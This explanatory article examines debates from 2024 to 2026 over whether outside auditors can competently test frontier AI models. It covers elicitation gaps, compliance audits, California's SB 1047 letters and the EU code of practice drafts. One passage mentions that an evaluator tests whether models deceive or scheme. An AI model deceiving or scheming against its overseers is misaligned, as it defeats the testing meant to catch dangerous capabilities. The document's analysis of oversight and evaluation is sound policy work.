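# The claim that outside auditors cannot competently test frontier AI models, in debates over mandatory audits (2024 to 2026)

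## What outside auditors and evaluators do, and what competence means for each

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually define the category by the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by ability instead, and includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that train these models, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

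Since 2024, lawmakers and officials in several US states, the US Congress and the European Union have weighed rules that would require outside checks on AI developers. Developers and industry groups have often replied that outsiders cannot do this competently, because qualified people are scarce, there is no settled method, or outsiders have never built such a model. The strength of this competence objection depends on what the outsider would have to do, and people use the word "audit" for two quite different jobs.

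### Who checks what

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. A compliance audit checks a developer's records, controls and conduct against a law or the developer's own safety framework, meaning its written rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risk. A typical rule requires certain safeguards to be in place before the release of a model that can do some dangerous thing. Twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025).

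Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their staff run the tests for dangerous capabilities, compare the scores with the thresholds in the company's framework, and pass the results to whoever decides on release. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and a few had early or additional access.

METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures how long and complex a task a model can finish on its own, and says it takes no money from frontier labs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. AISI's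 American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models before release. The big accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audit the books of nearly every large company and check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Security assessment firms such as NCC Group and Mandiant look for weaknesses in their clients' systems.

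A separate group of "AI auditors", including firms like BABL AI and Holistic AI, usually audits ordinary decision software, such as hiring tools covered by New York City's bias audit law. Complaints about the quality of those audits may be fair but have little bearing on frontier models.

### Elicitation, and an invented example

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that fails when the tester only asks it a question may succeed when the tester gives it a command line, splits the task into steps and allows it twenty tries. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and cites research estimating that the gain is comparable to that from five to twenty times more training compute.

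Much of the craft goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that plans its steps, runs its tools and feeds back the results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a set of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which complicates the comparison. For GPT-5.5 the gap was about 6 points. Still, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and the prediction failed. An older comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, found a bigger gap on software repair tasks, where the same model scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with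 heavy elicitation.

Test scores also depend on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes as it works) the tester allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. This raised scores by an average of about 12 points on both a set of very hard mathematics problems and a set of expert questions, though the gain varied widely between models. It added less than 2 points on two software engineering tests and a medical one. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they hit the limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers, most of them at AISI, also found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a tester who keeps the old budget can understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

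Some of the apparent skill in these results therefore reflects spending, since anyone with the funds can buy more tokens. But building a good scaffold takes skill and time. In one study, METR's engineers spent two to three weeks of work tuning scaffolds for two of the models, did less tuning for the others, and treated all the published scores as lower bounds.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a danger threshold of 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and a model that reaches it may not be sold without extra safeguards. The developer's own team spends six weeks on a model, builds a custom scaffold, and uses a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The model completes 60 tasks. An outside team has four days, a generic scaffold, and a version that refuses many of the tasks. In its tests, the model completes 20. The model has crossed the threshold, but anyone who reads only the outside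 report will conclude that it has not and does not yet need the extra safeguards.

Critics who doubt outside auditors' competence warn about this sort of failure, and the elicitation research makes it believable. A 40-point gap is larger than any single effect above, so it would probably take several shortfalls at once, which outside teams can easily have.

But the two scores don't show why the outsiders did worse. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time, and argue that a shortage of any of them can leave a dangerous capability undetected. As an example of limited time, they cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test. In the invented case, giving the outside team the unrestricted version, the developer's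 notes and the same six weeks would show the cause. If the team then reached 55%, the gap was mostly due to access, which the developer controls, and if it stayed at 25%, the gap was due to skill.

The developer's 60% is not the last word either. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the point that a developer's evaluation is also only a lower bound, because someone else may later draw more out of the model than its makers did. So long as the grading is sound and the answers have not leaked, every score is a floor. Two floors combine by taking the higher one:

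ability ≥ max(60%, 20%) = 60%

On this reading, a weak outside test doesn't reduce what the developer already knows, but it does harm when someone treats the low score as a clearance or uses it in place of the developer's own test. If the insiders had instead got 45% and the outsiders 65%, the outside test would have caught a threshold crossing that the developer missed, and it would hardly matter whose engineers were better on average. The objection applies much less to a rule that adds an outside test to the developer's own than to a rule that treats an outside pass as conclusive.

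### What a compliance audit needs instead

A compliance auditor in the invented case would start with the documents. The framework sets a threshold of 50%, and the test log records a dated result of 60%. The auditor would ask who approved the release, read the memo, interview the people who signed it, and check whether the extra safeguards were running on the day the model went on sale. If they were not, the developer broke its own rule, and an accountant could establish that without prompting the model.

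This auditor can fail because a log is missing or staff are afraid to talk. Homewood and colleagues list the material such a review could draw on, from organisation charts and internal reports to staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. Even generous disclosure may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. He said auditors mainly need access to people.

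Homewood and colleagues also rate the firms that could do the reviews. They rate the big accounting firms low on AI expertise and high on experience with compliance reviews. Evaluation bodies such as METR and Apollo Research get a high rating for AI expertise but a low one for compliance reviews, which they had never done. These ratings are the judgement of the co-authors, one of whom works at METR, and nobody has measured the firms' expertise or experience. The co-authors suggest using an accounting firm alone for a minimal review and pairing it with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one.

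The claim that outsiders lack the expertise can be a serious argument against requiring them to measure what a model can do, but a poor one against requiring them to check whether the company followed its own rules.

The separation is not perfect, though. If the developer's team had put little effort into the test and recorded 40%, every document would still be in order and the compliance audit would pass, with a dangerous model on sale. Some frameworks also contain promises about the quality of testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that commits the company to elicitation good enough to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". It gives the framework half marks for this because the company never showed that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. To judge whether a developer kept that promise, an audit team needs someone who knows elicitation.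 Judging another team's test is easier than running a better one, but most accountants could not do it.

Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" to include both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems. They say that an audit at the lowest of their proposed assurance levels cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation to bring out. Anyone reading a bill that requires an "audit" has to check the duties it lists to know which of these jobs is required.

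### Three forms of the objection

Some people who raise the competence objection doubt the outsiders' skill, others doubt that there are enough of them, and others say that the methods do not exist yet. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Form | The claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Outsiders cannot test or judge a frontier model well enough | Outside teams score far below the developer's team even with equal access, time and budget | Outside teams match the insiders, or find dangers the insiders missed |
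| Capacity | There are too few qualified people for the audits a law would require | Auditors turn work away, run late or send novices | Existing teams can cover the developers in question, or new teams form once there is paid demand |
| Standards | There are no agreed methods, so an audit result has no fixed meaning | Competent teams reach different verdicts from the same model or the same records | Different teams follow a published method and get the same answer |

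Some outsiders have built frontier models, though people who make the skill form of the claim often say that none have. People move between developers and evaluators, and Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials told her that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of frontier labs are well suited to evaluate models. If so, outside bodies can hire people with the necessary skill, but they lose some independence by doing so, since the people who know a developer's models best tend to have friends there and often own shares in the company.

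Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at bodies that would carry out the audits, describe the pool of technical experts as small. They have no obvious reason to understate the supply, so the admission deserves weight. But demand is small too. About a dozen companies publish safety frameworks, so a frontier law would probably require far fewer audits than finance does, where the four big accounting firms audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017. Nobody yet knows how many people each audit would need. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role. On that view, even a dozen audits would need a great many specialists, though a records check would need far fewer.

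The standards form of the claim has the best published support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating frontier models nascent and says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. But these problems apply equally to developers' own tests, so they are a reason to distrust any single test, whoever runs it.

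Compliance audits often lack a clear standard because the company's own safety framework is vague. Homewood and colleagues point to OpenAI's first framework, in which the company described its risk thresholds as "speculative". An auditor cannot determine whether a company exceeded a threshold it has not defined, but the company can fix this by writing a clearer framework.

### Drop, delay or train

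One response to the objection, in any of these forms, is to drop the mandate. That makes sense if the shortage is permanent, or if bad audits would be worse than none because people would trust them. The invented 20% score shows how a bad audit could be worse than none. It is hard to argue that the shortage is permanent, because people with the skill can change jobs.

Another answer is to pass the mandate but delay its effective date. This suits a shortage of people or standards that is already easing. But the shortage may not keep easing, because auditors learn by auditing, and firms have little reason to train staff for work that no one has to buy for years. A delay is also more harmful here than in most fields, because the models keep improving in the meantime.

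The third is to train and accredit auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. They also propose that policymakers monitor the number of auditors as requirements take effect, and provide training if there are too few. Lawmakers can combine this with a delay and use the time to train and accredit auditors.

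Accreditation has to address the conflicts of interest that arise when auditors hire from developers. Many of the best-qualified people own equity in a frontier developer, and barring them all might leave too few auditors to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, and let a developer's recent employees serve as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

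## California's SB 1047 in 2024: doubts about the state's expertise and about private auditors

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Companies and trade groups sent Sacramento many letters about the bill, most of them hostile. Few of the letters mention auditors, and the writers who doubted anyone's competence mostly doubted the state's.

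### The audit clause and how it changed

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

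Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The bill required the protocol to explain how the developer would test for the risk of "critical harm" (such as a weapon causing mass casualties, or cyberattacks on infrastructure doing $500 million of damage) and when it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and publish a redacted copy. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

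The audit requirement changed considerably during 2024. Spring versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the division's duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports. It would also have run an optional accreditation scheme for outside auditors. In June the Assembly committee made audits compulsory, so that from 1 January 2028 no developer could use or release a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor. A later version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required a yearly independent audit from the same date. By the end of August lawmakers had removed the division and accreditation from the bill and brought the start of the audits forward to 1 January 2026.

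With the division gone, the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, was to write binding rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models had to approve the rules, which also had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body since renamed CAISI. The board grew from five members in the June draft to nine in the final text, which included seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

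The timing was odd. The agency's rules were due by 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty began, so the first auditors would have had little to go on beyond the bill's instruction to follow "best practices for auditors". Anyone worried about the supply or quality of auditors would want the reverse order, with accreditation first and audits later, which is roughly what the June draft had. (The clause also cites the wrong subdivision for the agency's rules, which looks like a hurried renumbering.)

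The audit would mostly have checked compliance. The auditor would see unredacted documents, assess the developer's steps to comply, list any breaches, examine internal controls and sign the report. The developer would publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request. It would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The protocol had to be specific enough for "a third party to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which would have spared auditors some of the vagueness that Homewood and colleagues found in published frameworks.

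But the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, which also required developers to take "reasonable care" in testing their models and preventing critical harm. To check that part, the audit team would have needed someone who knew elicitation.

The bill gave courts some guidance on what reasonable care meant. One factor was whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. An auditor could have used the same comparison, though that standard is only as good as the other companies' protocols.

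### Anthropic's first letter: the state has never built a model

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It raised the objection about expertise more plainly than anyone else in the 2024 correspondence. It wrote that state agencies would have to define standards in a technically complex field without established best practices, and that they "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models".

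Anthropic was referring to the Frontier Model Division, the attorney general and the labor commissioner. It did not mention auditors in the letter, though the bill by then required audits from 2028. It did ask lawmakers to abolish the division, which would have accredited auditors under the June draft.

The bill would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before any harm had happened, so state officials would have had to decide what counted as adequate. The concern was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. An agency that had never trained a model might well guess wrong, and companies would then spend their effort on rules that didn't reduce the risk. As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety framework and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch.

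Anthropic therefore proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols. The state would step in before harm occurred only in narrow cases, such as a missing protocol, a lie about one or an imminent catastrophe. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to it.

Experience of building models surely helps in deciding which safety measures work. But in Anthropic's own example, the people who wrote the framework had as much firsthand experience as anyone, and the framework was still ambiguous. This is better evidence that the field was immature than that state officials lacked the skill to judge safety measures.

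Leaving the question to the courts after a catastrophe would also require competent outsiders. A judge or jury would have to decide whether the company's protocol met the standard of the time, and they have not trained frontier models either. A court would know what went wrong and could hear experts from both sides, but an agency can also hire experts, and it can act before mass casualties occur.

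Two of Anthropic's smaller requests concerned outside testers. It wanted the bill to expect less of companies on "independently reproducible testing procedures", because they were still changing their methods and could not describe every test before a training run that might last months. The complaint was reasonable, but granting it in full would have made an outsider's work harder. In the end lawmakers asked for records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, "as and when reasonably possible". Anthropic also wanted to fix wording that might have blocked external testing of a model that had not yet been tested, which suggests that it saw some value in external tests.

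### Anthropic's second letter: how the state would steer the auditors

The appropriations committee passed the bill on 15 August with significant amendments, which Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

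Auditing came first among Anthropic's remaining concerns. Lawmakers had abolished the Frontier Model Division but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could now set binding requirements for private auditors and would also issue non-binding guidance on protocols. Anthropic seems to have feared that the guidance would become binding in practice if the agency's audit rules required auditors to measure companies against it. The company also noticed that auditors would have to check the "reasonable care" language.

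Anthropic's best understanding was that none of this would lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to worry about. It wrote that the arrangement could produce "well-defined standards for auditors and a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if done well, but could pull audits away from the bill's core safety provisions if done badly. Anthropic was concerned about the instructions auditors would get, and did not address whether auditors were competent to carry them out.

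Further down, Anthropic wrote that AI companies are "currently better positioned than most other actors" to work out which practices prevent risk. It was arguing for giving companies a strong incentive to get the right result instead of prescribing their methods. In the same paragraph, it suggested "a system of private regulators" as one such incentive, alongside liability and insurance. Quoted alone, the first quotation could pass for a claim that outsiders should leave testing to the developers.

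Earlier in the letter, Anthropic had also listed third-party auditors first among a few ways to keep regulation adaptable as the technology changes. It complained that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans or the results of their tests. An outside auditor is the obvious remedy, though Anthropic asked for transparency without specifying a mechanism.

It is hard to get from these two letters to a company that thought outside audits were beyond outsiders. Anthropic doubted that California could write good safety standards in 2024. It called the remaining burdens "likely to be manageable". (A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed the successor bill, SB 53.)

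### Letters that leave the auditors out

Most of the other letters came from outright opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote for a coalition of business groups on 26 March. The coalition wrote again on 8 May, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also signed that letter. CalChamber issued its *Floor Alert* (2024) on 23 August, just before the Assembly vote. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill.

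SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA 2024) sent their own veto request on 30 August. NetChoice (2024), another tech trade group, signed a joint letter, also in August, with seven organisations, including the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, had written in March, and OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August.

None of these eight letters mentions auditors.

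| Letter | Did the bill require audits by then? | Nearest thing to a competence objection | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, 11 March | No | None about outsiders | Developers cannot certify a model before training it |
| CalChamber coalition, 26 March | No | Standards: best practices are unclear | Vague duties, liability, harsh penalties |
| CalChamber coalition, 8 May | No | Standards: federal and international bodies are still working out how to test | The same, plus the new state division |
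| OpenAI, 21 August | Yes | Capacity: too few experts in government | Frontier models are a federal matter |
| CalChamber coalition, 23 August | Yes | None | Liability, customer checks, shutdown rules |
| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | Yes | Standards: nobody can yet measure the risk | Liability for other people's misuse |
| NetChoice and others, August | Yes | None | The bill regulates development instead of misuse |
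| CalChamber coalition, 6 September | Yes | None | Liability, customer checks, shutdown rules |

The spring letters' silence about auditors proves little, because accreditation was then optional and no developer had to hire an auditor. By late August the bill required yearly audits starting in 16 months, and the opponents had clearly read the amendments. CalChamber complained that lawmakers had dealt only with side issues such as the penalty of perjury. NetChoice and its co-signers objected to the Government Operations Agency's new power to revise the definition of a covered model, but did not mention the agency's power over auditors, which is in the next subdivision of the bill.

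These groups were worried about liability. CalChamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. It compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car. The cost of hiring an accounting firm for an annual audit may have seemed too minor to discuss by comparison. Leaving the audit requirement out of a letter also didn't amount to accepting it, since all eight letters opposed the whole bill or urged a veto.

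Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns. Meta objected that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, an argument about where companies do business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

SB 53 passed in 2025 without annual outside audits, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* listed among SB 1047's "most controversial provisions". If the audits were that controversial in 2024, people must have objected to them somewhere other than in these letters.

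### No standards, and too few experts

SIIA and CTA came closest to an argument that would count against auditors. They wrote that the bill assumed standards existed to measure the risk of misuse and error in frontier models, which was "simply not the case," and that measurement science and metrics were still in their infancy. The coalition's May letter had made the point more mildly, saying that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standards body ISO were still settling how to test such models. The coalition wanted NIST to finish before California tied any protocols to NIST's standards.

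Some of the bill's other critics agreed. In an August 2024 letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, members of Congress called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill would rely on "significantly underdeveloped". Their criticism is harder to dismiss as lobbying because they were not selling models. The *Singapore Consensus* said much the same about the science of evaluation in 2025.

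SIIA and CTA were therefore right that standards were missing. They concluded that developers could not promise their models were safe, and so should not be liable if the models proved unsafe. But the lack of standards limits developers' own staff as much as an auditor, and it hardly affects most of what the bill's audit covered, such as whether a company had published its protocol and put a senior person in charge. It would have made the "reasonable care" part harder to audit, above all in 2026, before the state's rules were due.

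In OpenAI's letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, applied the capacity form of the claim to government. He argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because they had the technical expertise, and that states competing with them for "scarce talent and resources" would dilute the little expertise there was. OpenAI did not extend this argument to private auditors, although they would have drawn on the same pool of experts, which Brundage and colleagues also think is small.

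The argument would have been fairly weak against this audit clause. Anthropic expected the bill to affect large frontier labs and largely exempt smaller players, so there might have been only a handful of audits a year, and much of each audit would have been reading documents. A shortage of weapons specialists is a more serious problem for a state that wants to run its own tests, but under the final text California would have written rules and the developers would have hired the auditors.

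OpenAI, SIIA and CTA recommended handing the work to the federal AI Safety Institute or to agencies like it. SIIA and CTA wanted the institute to bring together "the experts and compute resources necessary to evaluate AI safety". The institute was also outside the companies and had not built a frontier model, so these groups evidently believed that an outside body could learn to evaluate frontier models if it had the staff and the computers.

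### What supporters answered

Hardly anyone had attacked the auditors, so Wiener and his allies had no need to defend them. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener replying to Kwon that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair to Kwon, who objected to giving the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models a role in national security, but he did not criticise the audit clause.

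The Assembly committee's analysis gives a fuller answer to the claim that the bill asked too much. The committee wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". This is also a fairly good reply to the argument that auditors lack standards. A company that has published its own safety framework can hardly complain that an auditor would have nothing to check it against, though the reply is weaker where the framework is vague.

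The committee did change the bill when opponents raised a valid technical objection. Under the spring text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model that does not exist. The committee quoted the complaint and removed the exemption. Perhaps a specific, well-argued objection to the audit clause, for instance about the missing year of rules, would also have persuaded lawmakers.

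The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In the arguments the committee printed, the first two wrote about catastrophic risk and the need for safeguards but did not discuss who would do the audits. The committee's list of registered supporters includes several groups that do technical safety research, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and Apart Research. Their support suggests that some people with relevant skills thought the bill workable, though these groups might also have hoped to do some of the audits. Accountable Tech (2024), an advocacy group, was unusual in naming third-party auditing as one of the bill's "crucial guardrails".

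The committee opened its analysis with a public letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Those incentives are a reason to want outside review, but legislators could not judge from them whether the reviewers would be competent.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message does not mention audits, auditors or their competence.

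Newsom's main objection was to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was talking about which models the law covered, although critics of audits use similar words to warn that people will trust a bad audit. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a company had deployed its model somewhere risky and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

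Newsom came closest to the argument about standards when he demanded that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He wrote that strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing rapidly, and that he would not settle for a law that was not informed by analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. This reasoning could support a case against audits, but Newsom used it against the bill's approach as a whole. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. Like the trade groups, he looked to the federal AI Safety Institute for guidance.

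Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", TechRepublic reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The sponsors promised to keep working on AI safety legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He responded to Newsom's phrase "certain safeguards and policies" by saying that the bill mostly told companies to have a policy, say what it was and follow it.

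Newsom meanwhile asked a group of experts, among them the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California develop "workable guardrails".

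## The EU code of practice, 2024 to 2026: whether external evaluation must be required when evaluators are few

On 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission began work on a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The experts who drafted it wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They asked for evaluations of the models' capabilities, whereas SB 1047's auditors would mostly have checked a company's records and conduct. A shortage of skilled people matters far more for capability evaluations, and developers soon objected that the field was too young to supply them. Under the final code, a company can release a model without an outside test on either of two grounds, one of which is that it failed to appoint an evaluator.

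### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. It puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. The Decoder's article *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* estimated that GPT-4 had already passed it.

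A developer of such a model has to evaluate it, including by attacking it to see how it fails (adversarial testing). The developer also has to assess and reduce the model's risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents. The guidance on who should do the testing is in the Act's preamble, where *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition, calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

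Microsoft took this to mean that the developer may choose. The drafters thought outside testing was appropriate in some cases and unnecessary in others, and that their code could specify which. The wording allows either reading because it doesn't say who decides what is appropriate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can decline to sign and show compliance in some other way, so a requirement in the code applies only to companies that sign. The code is also meant to help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, judge the companies that rely on it.

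The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the code, seeking people with no financial interest in the outcome. About 1,000 stakeholders were to discuss the drafts, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops for developers. They attached notes explaining many of their changes. The notes on outside testing are a useful record of what developers told them, although they do not name the companies.

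### From a plain duty to a duty with exceptions

The first draft of the code came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first version of the measure on external evaluation, as The Decoder quoted it, had no exceptions. Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and the measure gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of possible testers.

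The Decoder asked who could test the most complex models, and whether the AI Office had the expertise. As in Sacramento, a public body's competence was among the first to be questioned. Some stakeholders also disliked that the AI Office was named as a possible evaluator. The chairs later replied that developers could choose any assessor who met the criteria.

Some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter rules on outside assessment, and others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. As a compromise, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed requiring it only for certain risks. A developer would need outside assessors for a risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk. The draft gave the example of an assessment that depends on information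 sensitive to national security, where a government laboratory may well know more than any developer.

The second draft, which came within five weeks of the first, also contained the first written exception for a shortage of qualified assessors. A developer that searched in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests. It would then have to explain why it had no outside assessment in its model report, the document on a model's risks that goes to the AI Office. The chairs explained that developers in particular were worried about strict mandates because "the ecosystem remains nascent". Developers also feared that outside assessment would become a form of pre-approval, and some thought it unnecessary and onerous.

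The third draft was due in mid-February 2025 but appeared on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It was stricter about which models needed an outside assessment. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), outsiders would assess every systemic risk the developer had identified, however expert its own staff were. The developer could skip the outside assessment only if the model was at least as safe as one that had already been through the process or had been on the market before May 2025, or if it was safely derived from an earlier model.

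Stakeholders continued to tell the chairs that the "current evaluator ecosystem is not mature enough". In response, the chairs kept the exception for a failed search for an assessor and postponed the external evaluation duty until 2 November 2025. They described the postponement as a grace period for finding an assessor. Under the draft, a proper search could include a transparent public call lasting at least two weeks.

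A delay of less than eight months could not have produced many new experts, because one of the qualifications in the same draft was at least three years of applied experience in a relevant field. Existing evaluation bodies could have used the time to hire people and sign contracts. That would have helped if the bottleneck was organisation, but not if hardly anyone had the skill.

The think tank cep criticised the draft from the other side, complaining in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the drafters had "severely restricted" external audits compared with earlier versions. That is only partly right, since the third draft was narrower than the first but covered more risks than the second. cep's better argument came from the analyst Küsters, who warned that such loopholes favour "dominant market players who can carry out internal audits more easily". A company with a large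 testing team loses little by going without outside evaluators, but a small company may have no other way to test its models. However, large companies can also pay for outside tests more easily.

The drafters' treatment of compliance audits is harder to explain. The second draft required developers to assess, six months after releasing a model, whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Their own staff or outsiders could carry out the assessment, and the draft suggested a positive verdict from an external auditor as one possible measure of success. Developers complained of paperwork, and the chairs dropped the separate assessment from the third draft. The final code brings back a regular check, at least once a year in most cases, but does not require an outsider to do it.

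The EU therefore asks for outsiders to do the work that needs scarce skills, but makes them optional for work that an accounting firm could largely do. A shortage of skilled evaluators would seem to be a reason to do the opposite.

### Microsoft's case for making outside tests optional

Microsoft put its version of the argument to the German economy ministry. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists six papers that the company's German subsidiary sent to the ministry between December 2024 and June 2025. It sent its paper on the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, on 8 April 2025, nine days after the deadline for written comments to the drafters. National governments still had some influence because a board of their representatives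 was going to assess the finished code.

Microsoft wanted the code to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it. It objected to a requirement on grounds of capacity, writing that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few". It also objected on grounds of standards, saying that the science of evaluation was nascent and that the criteria for judging whether an external test is valid were still being developed. Microsoft argued that a mandate would therefore use up limited risk management resources without a clear benefit and, citing Recital 114, that it went beyond the Act.

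Microsoft did not claim in the paper that outsiders are less skilled than developers' own staff, and it allowed for cases in which they know more. It wrote that the code should encourage outside assessment when the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the internal expertise to assess them, and the developer can find qualified assessors.

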